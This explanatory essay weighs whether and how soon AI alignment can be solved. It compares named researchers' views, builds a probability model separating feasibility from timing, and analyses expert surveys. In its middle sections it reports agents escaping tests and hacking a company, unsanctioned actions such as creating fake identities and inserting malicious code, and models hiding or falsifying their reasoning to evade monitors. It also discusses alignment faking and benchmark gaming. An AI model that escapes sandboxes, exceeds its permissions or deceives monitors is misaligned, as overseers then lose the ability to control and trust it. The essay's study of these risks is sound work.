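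Claude had also taken over much of the team's work by the end of 2025. It wrote almost all the research code and did most of the reading of other models' transcripts. It had even passed the team's interview for brainstorming research ideas.

Hubinger agrees with much of this. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and he too wants AI to do most of the hard research eventually. But he gives several reasons to work on the hard problems before then. People may still have to do much of the work when those problems arise, and they will judge AI's help poorly if they haven't tried the problems themselves. Making the AI system doing the research trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems first. And if companies are racing each other, the AI may not have time to finish the research.

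Another difficulty, which a reader raised in reply to Leike's essay, is that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a safety argument. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the reviewers are copies of the same model and always err together, the chance is still 20%.

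AI may also speed up AGI research, which would leave less time to solve alignment. Ana thinks alignment will take 40 years and AGI 20. Suppose that ten years from now, AI begins to make alignment research four times faster. The remaining 30 years of work would take 7.5 years, and alignment would be solved after 17.5 years, before AGI arrives. But if AI makes AGI research four times faster too, the remaining ten years of work on AGI would take 2.5 years. AGI would then arrive after 12.5 years, five years before alignment is solved.

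Speeding up alignment and capabilities research by the same factor from the same date never changes which comes first. Automated research helps Ana only if it speeds up alignment more than capabilities, or if developers hold capabilities back. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on OpenAI's plans, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worries that AI able to do alignment research looks very similar to AI able to improve itself.

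So far, AI has taken over more of the execution of research than its direction. Fortune (2026) reported figures from OpenAI in September showing that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are hard to score, and that alignment research is one of these. He thinks researchers can get round this by making more of the work measurable, or by letting models try many ideas and keeping the best.

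### Progress that is too slow

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, sketched his impressions in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). One graph depicts models becoming better aligned as they become more capable. However, the stakes are rising faster. A model that occasionally lies may be tolerable as a chatbot but not when it runs something important.

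Barak doesn't think current alignment is good enough for AI systems to take over the research. He thinks AI will help but won't be a "magic bullet", and that people can't wait for it to solve the problem while companies keep giving it more important work. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments and a lot of computing power, rather than just one clever idea. If he is right about this, and Yudkowsky is right that the most dangerous experiments can't be repeated, the outlook is worse than Barak suggests.

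Barak considers a pause to buy more time impractical and isn't confident that governments would use it wisely, so he doesn't call for one. He doesn't say how many years alignment will take, or whether every part of it has a solution.

His colleague Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more alarmed in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He distinguishes goal alignment, in which an AI tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, in which it holds to good principles in unfamiliar situations and when it thinks nobody is watching. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

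An incident in 2026 shows the difference between learning a limit and reliably applying the principle behind it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki reports that the agents obeyed a limit on manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

Pachocki says nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and he doubts anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to watch what their systems do. OpenAI relies mainly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but its tests show this method is becoming less dependable. Models can now do more without writing their reasoning down, and are getting better at manipulating what they do write.

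Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is a claim about speed, but shortening it to "no lab has solved alignment" could make it sound like a judgement about feasibility. He wants companies to slow down, build an AI researcher and work on alignment with it. He doesn't say how long this would take.

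Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree with one another. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that researchers haven't found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders believe the problem is fixable, but others aren't convinced and say companies should stop training new models entirely.

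This disagreement may be about timing, though it sounds like one about feasibility. An employee who isn't convinced that the problem is fixable might think that no fix exists, or only that none will come before the next model. To find out which, an interviewer would have to ask what the employee means by "fixable", and by when.

### What the evidence bears on

Most of the evidence people cite in this debate concerns present methods and systems. Leike's audits show that developers can greatly reduce misbehaviour they know how to detect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) cautions that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. If it has, even the improvement in current models would be partly unreal.

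Hubinger accepts that the improvement is real, but thinks the hard cases remain almost untested. He cites a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that compares the possible difficulty of alignment to building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme, and settling P versus NP. If alignment requires only training away faults that people can easily detect, its difficulty is close to that of the steam engine, and Hubinger expects success in that case. He thinks a problem on the scale of Apollo is very possible, and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

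In early 2024, Hubinger listed several risks and was most worried about training AI on long projects in the real world, such as running a company. He gave this risk a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Such training would reward an AI for gathering resources and influence, and might produce one with lasting goals of its own, which it could protect by pretending to be aligned. When he wrote in November 2025, developers had done little training of this kind, so their models' good behaviour was weak evidence about how this training would affect them.

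The misbehaviour researchers had found by then was also easy to see, because models often wrote out their bad reasoning in full. Barak was hopeful for a similar reason. He saw no very significant scheming or collusion among models, so he thought developers could use them to monitor other models, though he warned that scheming would make alignment hard even to measure. Eight months later, Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a false "cover story". If they are right, some of the evidence for optimism came from conditions that are already disappearing.

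The incidents of 2026 are clearer evidence about present methods, because they show that training had not reliably kept the models involved within limits. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into a public software project.

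The incidents are mildly encouraging, though, about whether developers can try again after a failure. Everyone survived, and according to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Leike has this kind of correction in mind. The evidence would be stronger if the models had been capable of causing an irreversible disaster.

The same caution applies to reassuring assessments of risk. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently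 ruling out misalignment".

A tiger cub is fairly safe to keep in a flat because it is small, so its safety doesn't show that its owner knows how to train tigers. A year earlier, METR had also cited limited capabilities as one of its reasons for thinking that an older model, Claude Opus 4, posed little risk of sabotage. This reason will no longer hold as models become more capable, and anyone who wants to call the risk low will need a different one.

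Other evidence bears on how much time is left. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check their conclusions. If AI is speeding up research, though, there may be less time than people expected. Hubinger seems to have become more worried about this. Mills quotes a September 2026 post from Hubinger's account that describes development as "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

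This evidence does little to settle whether alignment is possible in principle. A success would show that it is possible, at least by the standard the system met. Failures are much weaker evidence, because the next method might work. After a hundred failed methods, Ben could be more confident that there is no solution, while Yudkowsky could still believe in his textbook.

### The answers side by side

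Some entries below are short versions of more qualified views. "Not stated" means the person gave no clear answer in the statement discussed here, though they may have given one elsewhere.

| Who and when | What counts as success | Possible in principle? | Possible with present methods? | Time needed | Can people retry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | AGI does one huge task, with under a 50% chance of killing over a billion people | Yes | No | 100 years would be enough, with unlimited retries | Not once AI is dangerous |
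| MIRI, 2025 | Superintelligence robustly pursues intended objectives | Yes | No | Not stated, but success within a decade is very unlikely | Hardly at all |
| Hubinger, November 2025 | AI smarter than people behaves well for the right reasons | Not stated | Only for faults that are easy to detect | Not stated | In practice on model organisms, but perhaps not in the real case |
| Leike, January 2026 | A trustworthy AI researcher, which then helps to align superintelligence | Increasingly looks so | Working well on current models, but not enough for superintelligence | Not stated | Developers can adjust safeguards gradually |
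| Barak, March 2026 | AI is reliable and honest enough for the work people give it | Not stated | Not yet | Not stated | Progress requires repeated experiments |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | AI keeps to human values even when unsupervised | Not stated | Not well enough to keep scaling at full speed for long | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hopeful laboratory staff in Mills, November 2026 | Control of the most advanced models | Yes, "fixable" | No solution found yet | Not stated | Not stated |
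| Doubtful laboratory staff in Mills, November 2026 | Control of the most advanced models | Not convinced | No solution found yet | Not stated | Not stated |

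## A probability model with separate terms for whether and when

A "yes" in the table may mean near-certainty or a hunch, and "not convinced" could mean anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that a solution exists. Probabilities can express these differences. They also make it possible to combine a belief about whether alignment has a solution with a belief about how long it would take to find one.

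So far, Ana has thought alignment would take 40 years, and Ben has thought it had no solution. Suppose they now agree to count a trustworthy AI researcher as a solution. When an interviewer asks them for probabilities, both are less certain than they sounded.

### Two numbers behind one forecast

The model uses two numbers from each person. The first, p, is the probability that people could reach a solution at all, given unlimited time. The second, m, is the average number of years it would take them if they could.

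Ana's p is 0.95 and her m is 42.3 years. She is nearly sure there is a solution but expects finding it to be slow. Ben's p is 0.25 and his m is 6.2 years. He thinks there is probably no solution, but that if there is one, it is fairly simple and researchers will find it soon.

To turn an average wait into the chance of a solution by a particular date, the model needs an assumption about how the chance is spread over the years. The simplest assumption is that, if a solution exists, the chance of finding it in the coming year is the same however long people have already been looking. Statisticians call such waiting times exponential. The wait for a radioactive atom to decay is an example.

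If people can reach a solution, the chance that they still haven't done so after t years is then exp(−t/m), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The overall chance of a solution by year t is therefore:

p × (1 − exp(−t/m))

For the next ten years, Ana's chance is 0.95 × 0.21, or 20%. Ben's is 0.25 × 0.80, which is also 20%. Their forecasts for other periods are different:

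| Years from now | Ana's chance of a solution by then | Ben's chance of a solution by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 36% | 24% |
| 30 | 48% | 25% |
| 100 | 86% | 25% |

Ana and Ben appear to agree if you look only at their ten-year forecasts. Ben's five-year forecast is slightly more hopeful than Ana's, even though he doubts that alignment has a solution.

Many other combinations of p and m also give 20% for ten years. Someone with a p of 0.5 and an m of 19.6 years would make the same forecast, as would someone who was certain of an eventual solution and had an m of 44.8 years. One forecast therefore can't determine both numbers.

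The average wait is also easy to confuse with the median, which is shorter because a few very long waits pull the average up. For exponential waits, the median is always about 0.69 times the average. If there is a solution, Ana's average wait is 42.3 years, but she thinks people are as likely as not to find it within 29.

### When AGI's date is uncertain too

To work out whether a solution will come in time, the model also needs AI timelines. For simplicity, suppose AGI is the AI that would be catastrophic without a solution. Suppose too that the wait for AGI is exponential, with an average of a years, and that it is independent of the wait for a solution, so that learning one date wouldn't change anyone's forecast of the other. The chance that the solution comes first is then:

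p × a/(a + m)

To see why, suppose a is 20 years and m is 10 years. If people can reach a solution, it is twice as likely as AGI to arrive in any given week, so it comes first two times out of three, which matches 20/(20 + 10). The formula then multiplies this by p because AGI always comes first if there is no solution.

If AGI is 20 years away on average, Ana gives alignment a 30% chance of being solved first and Ben gives it 19%. Ana's 30% is lower than the 36% chance she gives of a solution within 20 years, because AGI could arrive much sooner or later than average. An early arrival would lower the chance that alignment is solved first more than a late one would raise it, since her probability of a solution rises more slowly in later years.

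If AGI were 6.7 years away on average, Ana and Ben would both give a 13% chance that alignment will be solved before AGI. They would also agree about AGI, but disagree about nearly everything to do with alignment. If AGI were 100 years away on average, Ana would give 67% and Ben 24%. Ben's figure can't exceed his p of 25%, however long AGI takes.

### Ten years without a solution

Suppose ten years pass and nobody has solved alignment. Of 1,000 possible futures that match Ben's original beliefs, 750 are ones where no solution exists. In the other 250 a solution exists, and people find it within ten years in about 200 of them. That leaves about 800 futures in which nobody has found a solution after ten years, and one exists in only about 50 of those. Ben's p should therefore fall from 0.25 to about 50/800, or 0.06.

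Of Ana's 1,000 futures, 950 have a solution and 50 don't. People find the solution within ten years in about 200 of the 950. That again leaves about 800 futures in which nobody has found a solution after ten years, but about 750 of them contain one, so her p is still about 0.94.

Ana still thinks alignment is slow and gives a 20% chance of a solution in the next ten years. Ben is now almost sure that no solution exists and gives 5%. Their forecasts were identical ten years earlier, and both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

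Ten years without a solution wouldn't help an onlooker decide between Ana and Ben either. Both gave that outcome an 80% chance, so an onlooker who began by thinking them equally likely to be right should still think so. After 30 years without a solution, the onlooker should lean only slightly towards Ben, giving him a 59% chance of being right. After a century, that chance would be 84%.

A solution would help decide between Ana's and Ben's views mainly if it came late. Ana considered a solution in year 25 about 17 times as likely as Ben did, so it would strongly support her view. A solution in year three would slightly favour Ben's view, because he expected any solution to come quickly, but it would also prove that alignment is feasible, which he had doubted.

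*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and, if it is there, is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

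The searcher's hope for the next drawer rises because the desk has a last drawer. Ana and Ben's model has no such endpoint, so their hopes for the next ten years fall. The desk would be a better model if alignment researchers were working through a complete list of possible methods, but nobody has such a list.

Falk and colleagues also discuss a story in which Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. After five busts turn out empty, he is just as certain that the pearl is in the sixth. Someone who was initially 50% sure there was a pearl should by then be only 14% sure. Likewise, no number of failed years can lower a p of exactly 1 or change the p of 0 held by the original version of Ben.

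### Patients who never relapse

Doctors face the same difficulty when a treatment cures only some patients. Someone who is well five years after treatment may be cured or may still relapse. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces the first statistical model of this situation to J. W. Boag in 1949. Boag assumed that treatment had permanently cured some cancer patients and that the rest would die of cancer unless something else killed them first.

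These "cure models" have the same structure as the model of alignment, but with the good and bad outcomes swapped. A relapse corresponds to finding a solution, and a cured patient to a problem that has none. Ben needs the formula that Maller and colleagues give for the chance that a surviving patient is cured to update his beliefs. He began with a 75% chance that there is no solution and an 80% chance of ten years passing without one, so after ten years without a solution, his probability that none exists is 0.75/0.80, or about 94%.

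Maller and colleagues estimate from Boag's data on 121 women with breast cancer that treatment cured 30% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%. The data show almost no deaths from the disease after about 90 months, but one woman died of it just after ten years. Someone who stopped following the patients at 100 months could easily have thought she was cured.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with a leukaemia trial that followed 261 patients for up to 7.3 years. The trial recorded when each patient died, relapsed or completed the initial treatment without going into remission. The last such event came at 4.6 years, and the model estimated that 32% of the patients were long-term survivors. The researchers then removed all data after the first year. Patients were still relapsing and dying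 at that point, so there was no levelling-off to suggest that anyone was cured. When follow-up is too short, they write, cured patients and patients who will later relapse are "observationally indistinguishable".

Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) write in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* that short follow-up often makes the share of cured patients look too high, because patients who haven't relapsed yet can be mistaken for cured. The corresponding mistake about alignment would be to conclude that it can't be solved when it is only taking a long time.

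Silva-Resende and colleagues describe several rules for how long to wait. One is to wait until fewer than 10% of the patients who will eventually die of the disease are still alive. Applied to alignment, this would mean waiting about 14 years if Ben's m is right and 97 if Ana's is. Another rule is to wait until a surviving patient has a 95% chance of being cured. Ben would be 95% sure that alignment has no solution after about 11 years without one, but Ana would need about 250. The rules can't settle their argument, because using them requires an estimate of m, and Ana and Ben disagree about m.

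Doctors also have many patients, so with enough time they can measure the share who are cured. Nobody can measure p this way, because there is only one alignment problem. It is a degree of belief that has to rest largely on arguments about what alignment requires, such as those about impossibility proofs and present methods.

### Difficulty that could be almost anything

Ana can hardly be sure that the average wait is 42.3 years rather than 4 or 400. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, considered problems whose difficulty people don't know even to within a factor of ten. One of his examples was writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasted such problems with giving every child a laptop, which would be hard, but people could estimate its cost fairly well.

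His simplest suggestion is to spread the probability evenly over factors of ten. Suppose alignment will take somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years of research. That range covers four factors of ten, so there is a 25% chance that the answer lies between 100 and 1,000, another 25% that it lies between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on. If x is the lowest plausible amount of work and y the highest, the chance of success by the time people have done z is:

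log(z/x)/log(y/x)

Doubling the total work always adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether researchers go from 100 person-years to 200 or from 400,000 to 800,000. If they work at a steady rate, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so an early year adds much more than a late one. In the exponential model, by contrast, the chance of a solution each year stays the same as long as a solvable problem remains unsolved.

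For someone who knows almost nothing about a problem's difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests a Pareto distribution, which gives a substantial chance to extremely long searches. Suppose Dora is certain that alignment has a solution, and thinks researchers have already worked on it at a steady pace for 20 years. She might put the chance that it is still unsolved after t more years at:

(20/(20 + t))^0.55

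Dora gives 20% to a solution within ten years, as Ana and Ben do. She gives 40% to one within 30 years, 63% to one within 100, and about 12% to its taking more than 1,000. For most practical purposes, a solution in 1,000 years is the same as none. So even a p of 1 doesn't mean someone expects alignment research to succeed on any timescale that matters to people now.

If ten years pass without a solution, Dora lowers her forecast for the following ten from 20% to 15%. She has become more pessimistic but is still certain that a solution exists. This can't happen in Ana and Ben's model, because failure lowers p but never changes m. A more realistic model would let failure change both.

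Cotton-Barratt points out that a Pareto distribution treats a problem as certainly solvable, though some problems turn out to be impossible. Anyone less certain than Dora that the problem can be solved would still have to multiply her forecasts by p. Cotton-Barratt hopes that past problems might help people choose the exponent, which is 0.55 for Dora. But he has in mind problems that people have solved, and these might help with timing but can't show what p should be, because they exclude every problem that has no solution.

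An attempt may also fail because the approach is flawed, or because the problem is hard and a sound approach needs more work. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who thinks up approaches without knowing which are sound or whether the problem is easy or hard. The best strategy in this model is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. A solver who knew how hard the problem was would have no reason to go back.

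Wu's model allows the rate of success on a hard problem to be zero, in which case "hard" means impossible. Ten years of failed alignment research could therefore mean that there is no solution, that finding one will take much longer, or that researchers gave up too early on a method that works.

Forecasters have used similar reasoning about AGI. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, put probability distributions on the years, researchers and computing power that AGI would require, then updated them given that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Counting researchers and computing power as well as years is useful for alignment too, since ten years of work by a hundred people may achieve much less than ten years by ten thousand.

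### Research that more people can't hurry

The ten thousand may not be a hundred times faster, though, because some steps have to wait for others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Today's engineers couldn't do this in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times.

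AI research has similar limits. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some calculations within each experiment depend on earlier calculations. A million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating work and learn from one another's results. Trammell thinks the number of researchers who can usefully work at once is always limited, though better tools can raise that limit.

Suppose 10 of Ana's 42.3 years consist of steps that researchers can only do one after another, and that they can divide the rest perfectly among themselves. Doubling the number of researchers would shorten the wait to about 26 years, and ten times as many would shorten it to about 13, but no number of researchers could bring it below 10.

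If at least ten years of unavoidable steps remain, the exponential formula overstates the chance of an early solution. It gives Ana an 11% chance of a solution within five years, when the chance is actually zero. Someone who believes in such a minimum should add it to the model as a period in which no solution can arrive, and start the exponential wait afterwards.

Trammell's argument applies to capabilities research as well as alignment research, so these limits could delay AGI too. Adding researchers to both fields would favour whichever goal requires fewer sequential steps, and nobody knows which goal that is.

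The two waits may also depend on each other, because better AI can speed up alignment research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that current models let safety researchers get much more done than they could a few years earlier. The paper adds that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

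The formula for whether AGI or alignment comes first assumes that the two waits are independent. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, AGI takes 5 years on average and alignment takes 10. In the slow world, AGI takes 50 and alignment takes 100. If alignment has a solution, it comes first a third of the time in each world, so its overall chance of coming first is 33%. A forecaster who used the same figures but treated the waits as independent would also include worlds with fast alignment research and slow AGI, or the reverse, and would get 39%.

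For someone who expects alignment to take less time than AGI, the same mistake makes the forecast too low instead of too high. The error here is modest, but the link could matter more if AI speeds up one kind of research much more than the other. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the scariest scenarios are those where AI greatly accelerates capabilities, and people may have to do a lot of safety work very quickly as a result.

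### An estimate that leaves out "never"

Few people seem to have tried to estimate m. The forum post *Safety timelines* describes a meeting in London where fourteen people discussed the future of AI safety. They all drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard, but very few had ever analysed when alignment would be solved. The few who gave a forecast put a solution about 15 years away.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. Alignment would count as solved when the risk reached some low level, such as 1 in 1,000, which would take about 50 years.

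He expected steady progress because he thought opposing influences would roughly cancel out. The easiest discoveries come first, which slows progress, but the number of researchers was growing, and their experiments would become more relevant as AI came to resemble the systems that worried them. He called the figures very uncertain and wanted only a rough number to compare with other existential risks.

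The 50-year estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If research instead removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, the first year's progress is the same, from 50% to 49%, but later gains get smaller, and the risk takes about 308 years to reach 1 in 1,000.

McAleese's approach does have one advantage over Ana and Ben's model, which treats a solution as a single event. He models the risk as falling gradually, so forecasters can see how the date changes with how much risk they would accept. On his figures, someone who would accept a 10% risk would have to wait only 40 years.

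But his estimate has no equivalent of p. A straight line that falls by one percentage point a year must eventually reach 1 in 1,000, so he has assumed that alignment is feasible. If research could never remove five points of the risk, the line would stop falling after 45 years, and by his standard alignment would never be solved.

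## What existing surveys can and cannot show

To learn someone's p and m, a survey would have to ask whether alignment has a solution and, separately, how long people would take to find one. Researchers have mostly asked instead how hard alignment is, whether it is worth working on now, whether research is on track, and how likely AI is to cause a disaster. Ana and Ben could give the same answers to most of these questions, although a small 2021 survey comes close to telling them apart.

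### What "harder" could mean

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025.

About half the respondents read a passage by Stuart Russell. He argues that an AI's goals may not match human values, which are hard to define, and that a capable AI will protect itself and gather resources to complete its task. He compares this to King Midas, in whose story "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

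The organisers' page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives the full answers. When asked whether the argument points at an important problem, 41% of respondents called the problem very important and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. On the next question, "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?", 21% chose "much harder", 36% "harder", 30% "as hard", 10% "easier" and 3% "much easier".

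The survey did not offer "impossible" as an answer. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that a typical AI problem certainly has a solution and takes ten years on average to solve. Ana would call alignment harder because she expects it to take 42.3 years. Ben would call it harder because he thinks it probably has no solution, though he would expect any solution to take less than ten years. The 57% who answered "harder" or "much harder" could all think like Ana, or all like Ben.

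The comparison also depends on which other problems people have in mind. The same respondents forecast dates for 39 tasks, including folding laundry and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. In the preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), they put the mathematics 27 years away and the laundry less than ten. Someone thinking of laundry would find it easier to call alignment "much harder".

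Respondents also rated how valuable it is to work on Russell's problem today, relative to the rest of AI. 31% said it was more or much more valuable, 39% said as valuable, and 30% said less or much less valuable. Many respondents therefore thought the problem was important and difficult but did not think it deserved extra attention now.

Respondents could doubt the value of working on alignment now for several reasons. Some may think AGI is so far away that the work can wait. Others may think the problem can't be solved, or that later researchers will solve it easily with better systems to study. Someone with any of these views could still want more safety research of other kinds, and 70% of those asked did want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey defined such research broadly enough to include policy research and work on making AI easier to interpret.

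The anonymised answers are public, and most respondents also forecast when AI would match people, so someone could use those forecasts to narrow down what their other answers mean. A person who expects such AI soon is unlikely to mean that the work can wait. If that person also called the problem "much harder", they probably don't expect an easy solution either. They may then doubt that the work would achieve anything, but it would remain unclear whether they doubt it for now or forever.

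### Where "never" goes

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of the respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their answers are conditional forecasts. Someone who expects a war or a ban to delay AI by 20 years would have to leave that delay out, even though the delay would give alignment researchers 20 more years.

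Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats measure the same belief, but the average forecast reached 50% after 17 years with the first and 34 years with the second. Grace and colleagues combined the two to get a date of 2047.

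The questionnaire for the previous round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, had boxes for numbers and optional boxes for comments, but no box for "never". In 2023, some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" anyway, and Grace and colleagues changed these answers to 100 million years. They found that the exact number did not affect the results.

Next, they fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Gamma distributions describe waiting times, and the exponential waits in Ana and Ben's model are a special case. Every such curve eventually reaches 100%, so it can represent an extremely long wait but not a belief that something may never happen.

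Suppose Ben had answered the same questions about alignment. He would give a solution a 20% chance within 10 years, 24% within 20 and 25% within 40, and his forecast would never go above 25%. But a gamma curve fitted to those three points keeps rising, and passes 50% after roughly 3,000 years. Ben thinks there is probably no solution, but the average would include him as someone who expects one by about the year 5000.

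This hardly affects forecasts for the next few decades, because the curve stays close to Ben's answers there, but it hides his p. His raw answers in the other format would have revealed more. Asked for the number of years by which a solution would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being found, Ana would answer 5, 32 and 125. Ben would answer 3 for 10%, and "never" for 50% and 90%.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

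Another 774 respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their average forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. This is strange, because an AI that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The gap was even larger in 2022, when the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the two questions differ. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without disruption. Respondents reached the question about occupations after answering others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. The preprint adds that some people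 may have forecast when employers would adopt AI, although the question told them not to.

A gap this size could change someone's forecast of whether alignment will be solved in time. Suppose Ana took her AGI timeline from the survey and used the formula p × a/(a + m). She would give alignment a 43% chance of being solved first if she used the date for tasks, and 72% if she used the date for occupations, even though her views on alignment were the same. Ben's estimate would rise only from 21% to 24%, because he mostly doubts that there is a solution.

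The dates are also three years old. Grace and colleagues note that in 2023 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that AGI would arrive in 2039, and by 2025 it had moved to 2031.

Wording also affected the survey's answers about disaster. One random group of respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Perhaps the mention of control brought a particular danger to mind.

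"Inability" is ambiguous too. People might be unable to control AI because control is impossible, or because they haven't yet learned how, so Ana and Ben could both give a high answer.

The survey came closest to asking when any part of alignment would be solved in two questions about honest explanations. Asked about typical leading systems in 2028, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users would be able to know the true reasons for an AI's choices. Asked about 2043, the median respondent saw an even chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The answers might differ even if nobody expected progress between 2028 and 2043, because it is easier for some systems to meet a standard than for typical ones to meet it.

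### Asking when people should build AGI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. "P(doom)" commonly means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

One survey asked when "we should build AGI" and offered four answers: never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not at full speed, or as fast as possible. Most of the AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", but there was little agreement within or between the professions.

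The question is about what people should do, so the answers depend on values and other risks as well as on alignment. Ana might choose "eventually, but not soon" to allow time for a solution, and so might Carla, who thinks five years would be enough. Ben would probably choose "never", but so might someone who is sure that alignment has a solution and doesn't want machines to replace human scientists. A person who thinks alignment is impossible might still want AGI quickly if they don't expect unaligned AI to be very dangerous.

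Field asked respondents how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Someone who believes this may not think alignment needs to be solved, and so may have no opinion about how long solving it would take.

Field concludes that experts fall into two groups, those who see AI as a "controllable tool" and those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent". The statements behind the second label are much weaker than Ben's view, even though the label sounds like it. People in that group tended to agree that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Ana believes both, as does nearly everyone who works on alignment in the hope of solving it.

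Field's survey helps explain why many researchers put a low value on alignment work today. In his sample, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so this belief is probably a common reason, though his respondents and those of Grace and colleagues were different people.

He also found that 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. Many AI researchers may therefore have no settled view about whether the problem has a solution, and would have to form one on the spot when surveyed.

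### Solved in the normal course of work

Field took his statements from interviews that Vael Gates conducted with around 100 AI researchers in 2022. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked for the researchers' reactions. Field went through 42 of the transcripts, used the AI model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements.

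Some of the researchers Gates interviewed expected the field to solve alignment in the normal course of its work. They evidently think a solution exists, so their p must be high. But they could expect that solution in five years or in eighty, as long as they also expect alignment to keep pace with AI's capabilities. They might reasonably call special work on alignment today less valuable than other work, because they think the field will solve alignment anyway.

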